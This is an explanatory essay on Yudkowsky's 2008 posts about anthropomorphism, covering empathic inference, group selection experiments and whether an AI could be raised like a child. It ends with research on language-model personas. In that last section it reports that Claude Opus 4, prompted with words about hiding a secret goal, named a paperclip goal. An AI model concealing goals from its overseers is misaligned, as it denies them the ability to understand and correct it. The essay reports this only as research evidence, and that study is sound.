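# Yudkowsky's 2008 posts on anthropomorphism: "Humans in Funny Suits", "Anthropomorphic Optimism" and their companions

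## The four posts and how people predict other minds

In the summer of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky published four blog posts about anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting something that is not human to think, feel or choose as a human would. He was then writing about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had co-founded in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts cover evolutionary biology, psychology and science fiction, but their main purpose was to criticize how people talk about AI. Yudkowsky thought most confident predictions about thinking machines came from people imagining what they would do in the machine's place. He and Nate Soares return to this idea throughout their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

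The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic errors in human judgment. The blogger nameandnature (2008) described it as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky as one of its main contributors. The other main contributor was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In 2009 Yudkowsky's writing moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and Hanson then turned Overcoming Bias into a personal blog, according to LessWrong's *Robin Hanson* entry.

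Yudkowsky was posting almost every day that summer, mostly about the foundations of ethics, and the four posts lie scattered through that run. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong archive, has them under these dates:

- "The Design Space of Minds-In-General" (25 June 2008): the set of possible minds is so large, and human minds are so small a part of it, that almost nothing is true of every mind.
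- "Humans in Funny Suits" (30 July): people predict other minds by using their own as a model, which goes wrong when the other mind works differently.
- "Detached Lever Fallacy" (31 July): a loving upbringing makes a child kind by triggering machinery that the child already has, so it need not do the same for an AI that lacks the machinery.
- "Anthropomorphic Optimism" (4 August): people expect other processes to reach the outcome that they would prefer themselves, and then find reasons why it must happen.

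Yudkowsky often writes "optimization process" where another author would write "mind". The term covers anything that reliably steers toward some outcomes over others, whether or not it thinks. A chess player and natural selection are both optimization processes.

### The argument of "Humans in Funny Suits"

The title of *Humans in Funny Suits* is a phrase from science-fiction fandom for an alien who is really a person underneath. Yudkowsky begins with jokes about television aliens, who have two legs, a nose and good English, and then turns to how aliens think. An angular creature of pure crystal is still a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century. Real people from another time can be stranger, and Yudkowsky found the buttoned-up Americans of the film *Psycho* (1960) more alien than most aliens on screen.

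The argument starts from genetics. Humans reproduce sexually, so each child gets a reshuffled half of each parent's genes. Yudkowsky (2006) had already worked out the implications in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. If a complex organ needs ten genes acting together, and each gene is independently present in half the population, the chance that one individual has all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A gene that helps only when the other nine are present will then almost never help, and selection cannot spread it until the others are common. Complex machinery, including the brain's, therefore has to be much the same across a species, while individuals differ in simpler ways. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky took the point from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

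This step depends heavily on genes being inherited independently. Genes close together on a chromosome can be inherited together, which allows one species to carry several complex designs. The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male with different plumage and courtship, and a single inherited stretch of DNA determines which kind a male becomes. Nobody has found anything like that in human minds, so the step is fair as a rule about people, though it is less of a mathematical necessity than the chapter makes it sound.

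Yudkowsky next considers which minds human ancestors needed to predict. They netted and tamed animals, but the only minds they had to model in detail were those of human rivals and allies. Because those minds resembled their own, they could use themselves as the model. One reader objected in a comment on the post that evolution should also favour animals that can reason about their predators and prey, and that people often imagine what an animal is thinking even when it does things no human would. The objection has some force, since a tracker who has followed antelope for twenty years predicts them well. But that skill comes from long experience and quick correction, and nobody has had either with an alien or a new kind of machine.

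Yudkowsky argues that people predict one another by setting their own brains to imitate the other person's, a method he calls "empathic inference". A brain is too complicated to predict part by part, and he reckons that an equally complex physical system unlike the people studying it would take scientific lifetimes to unravel. Yet people predict one another in seconds, and imitation is the only way he sees for them to do it. A woman who wants to know what an enemy will do need not be angry herself. She holds a faint copy of the enemy's anger and beliefs in mind and sees what her own brain would do with them. This is his answer to readers who protest that they never assume other people are just like them. They can vary the moods, opinions and personality in the imitation, because these are settings on machinery that both people have, but they cannot vary the machinery itself.

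So empathic inference fails on a mind that has emotions humans lack, or lacks emotions humans have. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to see like an alien who grew up in four spatial dimensions. People can describe the alien, but they can't rearrange their visual cortex to see as it does. They notice that failure, but they don't notice when empathic inference fails, because it still produces the human answer, which feels like any other prediction. If an alien sits blankly through a Marx Brothers film, people naturally think that funnier jokes might work. Yudkowsky likens this to a traveller who speaks English louder and slower, believing that the meaning is somehow in the words.

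Yudkowsky argues that resolving to stop thinking like a human does not help, because the assumptions at fault are part of how people make predictions, not opinions they could identify and reject. He advises studying natural selection instead, which builds complex machines and has no feelings.

### The monster and the torn dress

The best-known illustration in the post comes from the covers of old pulp magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky suggests that the artist found the woman attractive and took this for a fact about her alone, like her height, when it also depended on the viewer being human. On this account, the artist never asked why a giant insect would want her, or reasoned that insects must desire women because all minds are wired alike. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the name "mind projection fallacy"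 to this kind of mistake, in which someone treats a state of their own mind as a property of the thing they are looking at.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky then imagines the illustrator replying that perhaps the insect starts out liking hard shells, but will realise that soft skin is nicer once it meets human women, and will use advanced technology to re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. Yudkowsky answers that the insect might be able to do this but has no reason to want to. A creature that likes shells has no standard by which soft skin is the better thing to like. The illustrator has again attributed a human preference to the insect, this time as a conclusion it reaches by reasoning. Each extra step in a long argument is another opportunity to make this mistake.

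The cover is a loose example of empathic inference. In Yudkowsky's account, the artist never takes the monster's place, whereas the woman predicting her enemy carefully takes the enemy's place. Someone could avoid the artist's mistake by asking what the monster wants, and still get the answer wrong by using their own brain to predict it. A more ordinary explanation is that pulp artists drew for human buyers, so a cover that sold magazines is weak evidence of what its artist believed about insects. The later edited text of *Humans in Funny Suits* at Read the Sequences omits the torn dress.

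Writers have the same defence. In a comment under the original post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that authors might know they will never create a real alien, and so settle for "hypothetical humans" who differ from us in one or two respects worth exploring. His example was the middle part of Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*, about family life in a species with three sexes. Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist at Carleton University, told its student newspaper, The Charlatan, that *Star Trek* had a television budget and that its creator, Gene Roddenberry, wanted viewers to feel for the aliens, which is easier when they look human. Under a 2012 repost of the essay, MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Humans in Funny Suits*, the reader OrphanWilde argued that *Star Trek* tells stories about humanity, and that people who complain about its aliens are the ones who have failed to imagine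 what science fiction is for.

One reader of the original post replied that Aaronson's argument doesn't matter, since Yudkowsky was describing an error, not reviewing television. The reader is right about Yudkowsky's purpose, but Aaronson's argument does show that the aliens on screen are poor evidence for the error, because unbiased writers would have had good reason to create the same ones.

### What people draw when nobody is paying

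In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals living on a distant planet, without the constraints of a budget or an audience. Most of the creatures had features "typical of animals on earth: bilateral symmetry, sensory receptors, and appendages", in Ward's words as quoted in *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, a 2021 comparison of Russian and Emirati participants who did a twelve-minute version of the same task. Davies summarizes this as people putting a chicken head on a person. Participants told to use their wildest imagination still drew symmetrical creatures with eyes and legs, and science-fiction authors showed the same tendency.

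In a later run of the task, 71 psychology students each drew a creature from a planet very different from Earth, then wrote down what had influenced them. Forty-five of them (63%) named at least one particular Earth animal. Only 19% of the statements mentioned other influences such as science-fiction books and films, so television does not seem to be the main influence. A separate group of 30 students had listed the first twenty animals that came to mind, and the animals on the most lists tended to be the ones the drawers borrowed from.

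These results support Yudkowsky's general claim that people cannot stop relying on the familiar just by trying, but they do not support his explanation of it. The students were inventing bodies, which he had set aside as irrelevant. They seem to have recalled a common animal and altered it, which does not require empathy.

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil on how people think about nonhuman minds. Participants said firmly that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Another group heard matching stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They made the same mistake, though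 significantly less often. Yudkowsky concludes that people who sincerely believe an AI is unlike a human will still picture it as one. The smaller effect for the computer suggests that the mistake depends partly on what people think they are dealing with. The mistakes concerned place and attention, so the experiment leaves open whether people would as readily attribute human motives to Uncomp, as the argument about AI requires.

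### Simulation or theory

The post presents imitation as the only way anyone could predict a mind, a claim that philosophers and psychologists had by then debated for about twenty years. Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman defended a view close to Yudkowsky's, called simulation theory, in which people feed pretended beliefs and desires into their own decision-making and see what decision results. Opponents such as Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman held that people have a mostly unspoken theory of minds, with rules such as "people look for a thing where they last saw it", and reason from these rules much as they reason about tools or the weather.

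Both theories can explain the results of the most famous experiment in the field. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. When asked where the boy will look for it, children under four mostly point to where the chocolate is now. Theory theorists say these children have not yet learned that beliefs can be false, while simulation theorists say they cannot yet set aside what they themselves know when they imagine being the boy.

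Evidence from brain injuries somewhat favours simulation. In 2000 Andrew Calder and colleagues described a man who, after damage to a brain region called the insula, felt less disgust than other people and had trouble recognising it in faces and voices, though he recognised most other emotions. If he had been relying on stored knowledge about disgust, it is hard to see why the two impairments would have occurred together.

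Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued against simulation theory by pointing to predictions that people get wrong. They cited a lottery experiment by Ellen Langer in which office workers who had picked their own one-dollar ticket wanted more than $8 on average to sell it, while workers who had been given a ticket wanted about $2. People who hear the set-up rarely expect such a gap. If they made predictions by simulating the workers with their own minds, the simulation should produce the same gap and they should expect it. Simulation theorists reply that imagining a ticket is not the same as holding one, so the simulation starts from the wrong input.

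Goldman and Nichols and Stich all later adopted mixed accounts, in which people use both simulation and theory. That is probably the safest position, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument without refuting it. A theory of minds learned entirely from humans will also mislead people about aliens, but teaching can correct a theory in a way that it can't correct a person's own emotional machinery. One mildly autistic reader of the post reported having learned to guess what others think, using the same faculties for people as for car engines and computers. This is one person's impression, but it describes a way of predicting people that the post rules out. The same reader suspected that it led to more anthropomorphism rather than less.

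### Faces

Yudkowsky also writes that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. He bets that the next angry alien or AI on screen will show anger with a human expression. The 2006 chapter cites the psychologists Paul Ekman and Dacher Keltner for the claim about shared emotions and expressions. Ekman's best-known evidence came from the Fore people of New Guinea, who matched photographs of faces to short emotional stories much as Americans did.

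The claim that each emotion has a universal facial expression is more doubtful now than it was in 2008. Critics pointed out that a short list of choices pushes people toward agreement. When Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba villagers in Namibia to sort photographs of faces freely, in 2014, the piles did not match the supposedly universal emotions. Two years later, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed gasp, which Westerners call fear, as a threat. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the field in 2019 and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but on average less than a third of the time, and that they scowl for many other reasons. However, in 2021 Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues ran a neural network over six million videos from 144 countries and found sixteen kinds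 of expression turning up in similar situations across the world. The evidence therefore supports some regularity across cultures, but not a fixed face for each emotion in every culture. Yudkowsky's genetic argument does not depend on fixed expressions, because it is about machinery inside the head, and the same machinery could drive different signals in different places.

### Experts, and what a warning is worth

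In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) measured whether AI researchers, too, describe language models in humanlike terms. Developers first train these systems to predict text, mostly text by people, and then train them further to act as assistants. To score an abstract, a program hides the system's name in a sentence and estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". If so, the sentence counts as humanlike, and one such sentence is enough for the whole abstract to count.

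| Abstracts | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those preprints that mention language models, same period | over 40% | 48% |
| Computational linguistics papers (ACL Anthology), 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The preprint figures are based on 158,847 papers, and the older series on 41,836. The axis on Ibrahim and Cheng's preprint chart stops at 30%, below the percentages in their text, so the rise is more reliable than the level. A researcher who writes that a model "hallucinates" may know exactly what the program is doing and want a short word for it, so humanlike language doesn't by itself show a mistaken belief. Ibrahim and Cheng credit anthropomorphic thinking with some real advances, such as getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step, but they argue that the habit narrows what researchers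 try. They point, for example, to methods that let a model reason in its internal numerical states without putting each step into words.

Even experts anthropomorphize. In the first comment under *Humans in Funny Suits*, someone writing as an economist says that telling people to stop does very little good. The commenter argues that a general warning about bias can only make people less certain about everything. A warning that they judge badly when drunk is far more useful, because it also gives them reason to be more confident when sober. The commenter wanted Yudkowsky to name the situations in which people are most likely to mistake aliens for humans.

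This seems to be the most useful criticism the post received, and the post does not contain a good answer to it. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo had proposed something similar a year earlier. In their account, people anthropomorphise more when they know little about a thing and so fall back on what they know about people, when they badly want to explain or control it, and when they are lonely. At least the first two conditions hold for most people thinking about a future AI. Another reader of the post added a rule of thumb for invented minds, that it is easier to imagine a human with something missing than a human with something added. Someone else agreed, replying that *Star Trek*'s writers had meant to give the Vulcans an extra feature, logical behaviour, but had produced people who behave like humans and then complain that it isn't logical.

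Yudkowsky's remedy in the 2006 chapter was to practice by studying evolutionary biology, "preferably evolutionary biology with math". He recommended this field because biologists had once tried to predict natural selection by imagining what they would do in its place, and their mistakes were on record.

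## The biologists who expected foxes to limit their breeding

"Anthropomorphic Optimism" builds on "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism", a November 2007 post in which Yudkowsky told the biologists' story. The biologists wanted to explain why most animal populations don't eat everything in their habitat, even though most animals can breed fast enough to do so. In 1962 Vero Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at the University of Aberdeen, proposed that animals limit their own numbers. He argued that they learn how crowded their group is from mass displays such as flocking, and that contests over territory and rank then keep some of them from breeding. In his view, groups without such habits strip their food supply and die out, and restrained groups spread into the empty land. Warder Allee, an ecologist at the University of Chicago, had earlier placed a similar emphasis on cooperation in animal groups.

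The theory relies on group selection, which is evolutionary change caused by some groups surviving or multiplying more than others. In Yudkowsky's version, foxes have fewer cubs to avoid running out of rabbits, though he admits in the 2007 post that the real dispute was over other species. Wynne-Edwards's best-known studies were of red grouse, which eat heather.

### Why restraint loses inside a group

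A restrained fox cannot reserve the rabbits it spares for other restrained foxes. Its greedy neighbours eat them too, and raise more cubs on them. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, a set of university course notes, calls such animals cheaters and adds that they have an advantage because individuals breed and die much faster than groups do. Suppose restrained foxes have 3% fewer offspring than the others, and half the group carries the gene for restraint. If nothing else intervenes, the gene's share falls to a third after about 23 generations and to less than 5% after 100.

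Restraint can still spread if restrained groups do better than greedy ones by enough to outweigh this steady loss. Yudkowsky gives the condition as C/B < F_ST, where C is what an animal loses by the act, B is what others gain, and F_ST measures how closely related an animal is, on average, to the neighbours who share the benefit. If neighbours are no more closely related than strangers, F_ST is zero and no benefit is large enough.

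He illustrates the difficulty with a computer simulation. Altruists lose 3% of their fitness, a group of only altruists is twice as fit as a group with none, and each group has 25 members. Migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. This produces a lasting mix of altruists and selfish individuals. When the groups have 50 members, or altruists lose 6% of their fitness, only the selfish remain. Group size matters because group selection depends on differences between groups. If half of all foxes are altruists and groups form at random, the share of altruists typically varies by about ten percentage points between groups of 25, but by only about seven between groups of 50.

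John Maynard Smith had reached a similar result in 1964 with a model of mice living in haystacks. Aggressive mice took over every haystack they entered, so restraint survived only where aggressive mice rarely got in. Wynne-Edwards replied that the model's assumptions were unrealistic. Nobody had measured the costs and benefits for real foxes, and Yudkowsky says only that the theory was possible but very difficult to make work. He thinks observation settled the matter, since populations of predators and prey crash all the time.

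### Searching in a different order

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks why intelligent people found the theory so natural. He describes a tribe that expects a food shortage. Someone might propose that each couple stop at one child, but nobody would propose that couples have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat other couples' children, starting with the girls. That plan never occurs to anyone, just as nobody facing a famine considers hopping everywhere on one leg. There are too many possible plans to examine them all, so a useful brain goes straight to those that rank high by its own preferences.

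But a plan ranks high or low only for a particular optimization process, and another process will search in a different order. Natural selection does not exclude cannibalism. Genes for breeding freely and eating the neighbours' young would quickly replace genes for restraint, and Yudkowsky thinks the two are about equally simple as mutations. A biologist who looks for evolution's solution by waiting for a good idea to occur to him is therefore using a human ranking instead of natural selection's.

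Yudkowsky's complaint is that people who hear that evolution, or an AI, does not work as they do hardly ever drop the conclusion they reached by assuming it did. They find a new argument for it, in this case that natural selection will favor restrained foxes because they will outbreed the others. A biologist who said openly that evolution would restrain predators because he would do so himself would be easy to correct. The new argument hides that reasoning, though the conclusion is as wrong as before. This is the anthropomorphic optimism of the post's title. It goes further than the empathic inference of the earlier post, because the person doing it may sincerely deny that evolution resembles a mind at all.

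Yudkowsky traces the habit to tribal politics. Our ancestors had to persuade others that what they wanted was good for the tribe, and those who failed could die. The later book text of *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on Read the Sequences, gives the example of a man named Uglak, whose rival persuades the tribe to execute him. Yudkowsky adds that people argue better for what they believe, so evolution gave them an instinct to believe sincerely that other people's goals require the policy they themselves favour. The instinct is somewhat useful with people, who can change their minds, but arguments cannot influence natural selection.

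Two readers doubted the step about sincerity. One, writing as Hopefully Anonymous, was not sure that honest believers usually persuade better. Michael Vassar asked for evidence and pointed out that most people detect lies at about the rate of chance. He was nearly right, as Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research in 2006 and found a rate of 54%. If listeners rarely catch a liar, sincerity helps a speaker little. Most of those studies, however, used strangers, while members of a small tribe knew one another for life. Some later evidence also supports Yudkowsky. In 2019 Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele told some participants that they could earn money by convincing interviewers that they had done well on a test. Those participants became more confident in private, and greater confidence helped them to convince the interviewers. The rest of the post doesn't depend on this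 explanation, because people may rationalise even if the habit has another origin.

J Thomas raised a more awkward objection, that human groups short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours, castrated the men and let the women's children die. Thomas concluded that Yudkowsky had overlooked this because he was a good man, and had applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of such things, only that the reader wouldn't and the group selectionists hadn't. Anthropomorphism, he wrote, "can just as easily be 1st-World-o-morphism and usually is". The reply is sensible, but it changes the diagnosis. If the options people overlook depend on where they grew up, the fault lies more in a narrow range of examples, which reading history could widen, than in the mental machinery all humans share.

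### Wade's beetles

The post cites a laboratory experiment by Michael Wade, a biologist at the University of Chicago, as evidence that natural selection searches in a different order. According to Yudkowsky, Wade created the extreme conditions that group selection needs, and "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae".

In work described in his papers of 1976 and 1977, Wade kept populations of red flour beetles in small containers of flour. Each treatment had 48 populations, and each population started with 16 adults. After 37 days, about long enough for an egg to become an adult, he counted the adults. In one treatment he used the largest populations to found the next 48, and in another the smallest. In a control treatment, every population founded exactly one successor, so selection could act only among the individuals within each population. In a second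 control, he chose the parent populations at random.

The lines separated within three or four generations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a 2014 paper on a related problem, reports that after nine rounds of selection the populations chosen for large size averaged 178 adults and those chosen for small size averaged 20. The controls started at more than 200 adults and fell to about 50.

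The fall in the controls matters a good deal for Yudkowsky's argument, because nobody was choosing small populations there. Wade attributed the decline to selection among individuals. Cannibalism is an obvious way for it to happen, since a beetle that eats an egg gets a meal and removes a competitor. Choosing the smallest populations therefore pushed the beetles in a direction they were already going. Group selection had to overcome individual selection in the other treatment, where Wade chose the largest populations and kept them near their original size while the controls shrank. Yudkowsky leaves out this half of the experiment, in which selection between groups held back behaviour that was good for the individual and bad for the group, as Wynne-Edwards had said it could.

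Cannibalism was also only one of several causes. In his 1976 paper, Wade attributed part of the difference in population size to the combined effect of changes in the number of eggs laid, development time, body weight and the rate of cannibalism. He returned to these traits in a 1979 paper on the "primary characteristics" of the selected populations. If egg-laying helped to explain the difference, the beetles in the small populations must have been laying fewer eggs than those in the large ones. Something close to restrained breeding therefore seems to have been part of the result, although Yudkowsky presents it in his 2007 post as what did not happen.

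The detail about female larvae is harder to trace. The footnote at Read the Sequences cites the 1976 paper as a whole, and the paper's summary of its findings does not mention the sex of the victims. The design also gives little reason to expect a preference for females, because a missing male lowered the 37-day count as much as a missing female did. Unless a passage in Wade's papers supports the detail, it should not be repeated as a finding.

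The beetle experiment also differs from the fox case in how groups were selected. Wynne-Edwards thought that groups survived by not exhausting their food. Wade selected populations for having few adults on a certain day, regardless of the state of the flour, so he did not test whether famine would favour restraint. In the comment *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, one reader argued that the beetles prove group selection, since the populations became small and it doesn't matter how. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky was attacking the appealing picture of animals sacrificing themselves, and the bias behind it, rather than every form of group selection.

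### Hens, mice and a disputed wiki entry

Later experiments supported the first reader's side. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, began selecting White Leghorn hens in 1982. Hens crowded in cages peck one another, often to death. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed each family of sisters and half-sisters together in a cage, then kept or rejected the family as a whole. Yearly deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 a year to 237. Most of that gain came from better survival, which doubled on average, while the laying rate of living hens rose by about a third.

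David Sloan Wilson, an evolutionary biologist who has defended group selection for most of his career, includes a second line of hens in his account at Prosocial World, bred from the best layer in each cage. He says their output fell because the best layer was often the bird that bullied the others, and that after six generations the cages held "a nation of psychopaths". The fall in deaths is striking by itself, but Muir's summary doesn't support Wilson's account of the second line, because it compares the family-selected hens only with an unselected line kept one to a cage.

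Some biologists object that the hens were relatives, so this was kin selection, in which a gene spreads by helping relatives who carry copies of it. Wilson replies that both of his lines consisted of siblings, so kinship can't explain the difference between them. The two descriptions largely agree on the mathematics, since the condition C/B < F_ST is a statement about relatedness. More importantly for Yudkowsky's argument, neither description implies that selection will produce kindness, and the hens became peaceful because a breeder removed the violent families.

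Wilson also says that Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, and Lori Stevens reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1997. In every experiment, selection between groups had an effect, even when selection within groups opposed it. Goodnight expected the review to change minds, but by Wilson's account it changed hardly any. The experiments revealed a weakness in the older models, which had treated selfishness and altruism as the direct effects of single genes. A bird's egg-laying in a crowded cage also depends on its neighbours' genes. Selecting whole cages can act on these combinations of genes, which selecting single birds breaks up. A lecture from the University of Utah makes the same point about Wade's beetles, which responded more strongly than the models predicted. It also reports that most biologists doubt group selection matters much in nature. Natural groups usually differ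 less from one another than individuals do, and they last much longer.

Group selection does seem to matter sometimes. Sinervo describes a gene in house mice, the t-allele, that is in 85 to 95% of the sperm of a male with one copy and makes a male with two copies sterile. Richard Lewontin calculated that the gene's frequency should settle at 0.70, but in wild populations it was 0.36. The likely reason is that the mice live in groups with about two breeding males, and when both are sterile the group dies out, along with its copies of the gene. Group selection would also win in the 2007 post's simulation in a case like this, where the groups are tiny and the penalty is extinction.

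The LessWrong wiki's entry on group selection was much less cautious. It said that proposing the idea was guaranteed to make professional evolutionary biologists roll their eyes. Phil Goetz, a regular contributor, added a dissenting section, which survives in the edit history of Alignment Forum's *Group Selection*. He objected that arguments against genetic selection for altruism were being used to dismiss a different process, the spread of cultures, such as religions, that help their groups. He also wrote that the mathematical model cited in the entry never let groups be selected against, and so could not test the theory. The simulation in the 2007 post may have the same flaw. Yudkowsky describes individuals migrating between groups but mentions no step in which a whole group dies, and Wynne-Edwards's theory relied on group extinction.

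Yudkowsky removed the section, offering to link to Goetz's opinion but saying it was not common enough to deserve "primary billing". That was defensible as a judgement about what most biologists thought. Steven Pinker (2012) similarly argued in *The False Allure of Group Selection* that group selection makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. Goetz made a weaker point when he cited selection among species as a kind of group selection. A reader of the post *group selection update* answered that species exchange few or no genes, so the usual objection to group selection, that migrants blur the differences between groups, does not apply to them. Yudkowsky's 2007 post is more careful than the wiki entry. It says that group selection had revived in a very different form, and that calculations which ignore population structure will be wrong.

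### Did wishful thinking cause the mistake?

Wynne-Edwards could be wrong about evolution without having reasoned in the way Yudkowsky describes. Marcio Baraco, another commenter, complained that Yudkowsky was "predicting the downfall of their theories after the fact". The complaint is fair insofar as the 2007 post calls the beetles' cannibalism obvious in retrospect. Neither post reports a test of whether people fail to think of cannibalism, which would require describing Wade's set-up to people who don't know the result and asking them to list what the beetles might do.

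The biologists may simply have chosen the wrong cause for something they had really seen, in which case their mistake would give less support to the theory of bias. Many birds do lay fewer eggs than they could, and Wynne-Edwards mistakenly thought this restraint benefited the group. David Lack, an ornithologist at Oxford, explained it without group selection. Parents that hatch more chicks than they can feed end up raising fewer of them, so a bird that lays a moderate number of eggs leaves the most descendants.

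The available evidence of how the biologists thought, which comes from their lives and writings, gives Yudkowsky some support. Allee was a Quaker and a pacifist, and the historian Gregg Mitman has shown that Allee's research on animal cooperation was closely tied to his hope of finding a biological case against war. Wilson, though he was on the other side of the argument about evolution, wrote in 1983 that the conflict between selfishness and service to others is so familiar in human life that biologists had taken both for granted as starting points.

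Wynne-Edwards drew on *The Population Problem*, a 1922 book by Alexander Carr-Saunders about how human societies limit their numbers. This makes it look more likely that he reasoned from people to animals, as Yudkowsky says he did. But the methods Carr-Saunders described were abortion, the killing of newborn children and abstaining from sex. Since Wynne-Edwards had learned from the book, it is hard to believe that the idea of a group staying small by killing its young could never have occurred to him.

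## Whether an AI can be raised like a child

People who build an AI can hope to influence how it turns out, whereas biologists could only explain what natural selection had already produced. Yudkowsky often heard people suggest giving an AI kind, occasionally strict parents so that it would grow up good, as most children do. He answered this suggestion in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences.

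The title comes from an old science-fiction show that Yudkowsky had only heard about from someone at a convention. In the show, evil aliens can dematerialise their ships and fly through asteroids. After capturing one of these ships, the heroes' captain finds a lever on the bridge, decides it must control dematerialisation, pries it off and takes it home. His own ship can then dematerialise too.

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had long been making the captain's mistake. An older kind of program stored knowledge as statements such as "apple is-a fruit". When a person reads "apple", the five letters are enough to call up the taste of apples, the ability to recognise one from an unfamiliar angle and the movements for picking it up, because the reader's brain already has the machinery. In the program, the word connects only to a few other words.

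People notice the word but overlook the machinery, because the word comes and goes while the machinery is always running. If the ability to recognise apples switched off every few minutes, everyone would know they had it. Similarly, parents see children with kind and unkind upbringings turn out differently, but every child they have met had a human brain, so upbringing alone seems to determine how children turn out.

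### Fur, creoles and paperclips

The biological part of the argument is about conditional responses, traits that an organism develops only when its environment triggers built-in machinery for them. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs genes for the fur, a way to detect cold and a connection between the two, while an animal that always has thick fur needs only the genes for the fur. Yudkowsky calls it a truism of evolutionary biology that a conditional response takes more genetic machinery than an unconditional one. Yet people who see an animal's fur thicken after a move to a cold place tend to credit the weather rather than the genes.

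Yudkowsky's truism has exceptions. A Siamese cat is dark only on its cooler parts, such as the ears and tail, because a mutation makes a pigment enzyme fail at normal body temperature. Here the response to cold comes from a fault, and a cat that is dark all over needs a working enzyme. The truism is more reliable for useful responses that selection had to build, and returning kindness for kindness is probably one of those.

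He applies the same reasoning to culture. A fish can't be raised as a Mormon, because it lacks what a child's brain contributes to absorbing a religion. Children also add to what they absorb. Those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a full language with grammar that the mixture lacked. Linguists disagree about how much of that grammar the children invent and how much comes from their parents' native languages. Deaf children in Nicaragua are a clearer example, because from the late 1970s they developed a new sign language at school without any fluent signer to learn from.

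Natural selection may have given children a tendency to return good for good and harm for harm, because doing so benefits people who meet repeatedly. Loving parents trigger the tendency to return good. A machine built only to make as many paperclips as possible has nothing that responds to love, so Yudkowsky concludes that it would still maximise paperclips after a loving childhood.

Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write an AI's childlike responses to upbringing "line by line". Before affection could prevent a teenage rebellion, for example, someone would have to write the code for resenting low status and plotting revenge. He thought it would be easier to program niceness directly, and that an AI unsure of the rules could ask about them instead of misbehaving to find out, as a child does. He also warned that the word "learning" is too simple for a structured response that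 somebody has to get right. But he did not consider that a machine might pick up such responses from human writing without anyone designing them.

### What training on human text builds

A language model's responses come from a network of numbers that a program keeps adjusting to improve its predictions of human text, and nobody writes them line by line. A system that keeps track of gratitude will be better at continuing a story in which someone receives unexpected help. Because the people in the text respond to kindness and cruelty, training can build machinery that responds to them too.

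A comment under *Using examples of people being stupid*, a later post by another writer, had raised a version of this possibility. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, since nobody knows how alien technology works, and aliens who wanted easily reconfigured ships might put the whole mechanism in the lever. The commenter joked that a shaman who had just seen his first car was probably writing about the Detached CD Player Fallacy. The captain still had no good reason to expect his plan to work. But people have to look to find out how much of a mechanism comes away with the lever, and a large part of everything humans have written carries far more of the mechanism than the word "apple" does.

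The best-known account of what language models take from human writing is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The three researchers propose that a model first learns to produce many personas, or characters with consistent traits and motives, ranging from real people to fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. They recommend asking what sort of person would give a certain answer, which is close to the method Yudkowsky told people to give up.

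Some of their evidence is odd behaviour that nobody had a reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. Its training probably didn't reward that goal, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, including Yudkowsky's.

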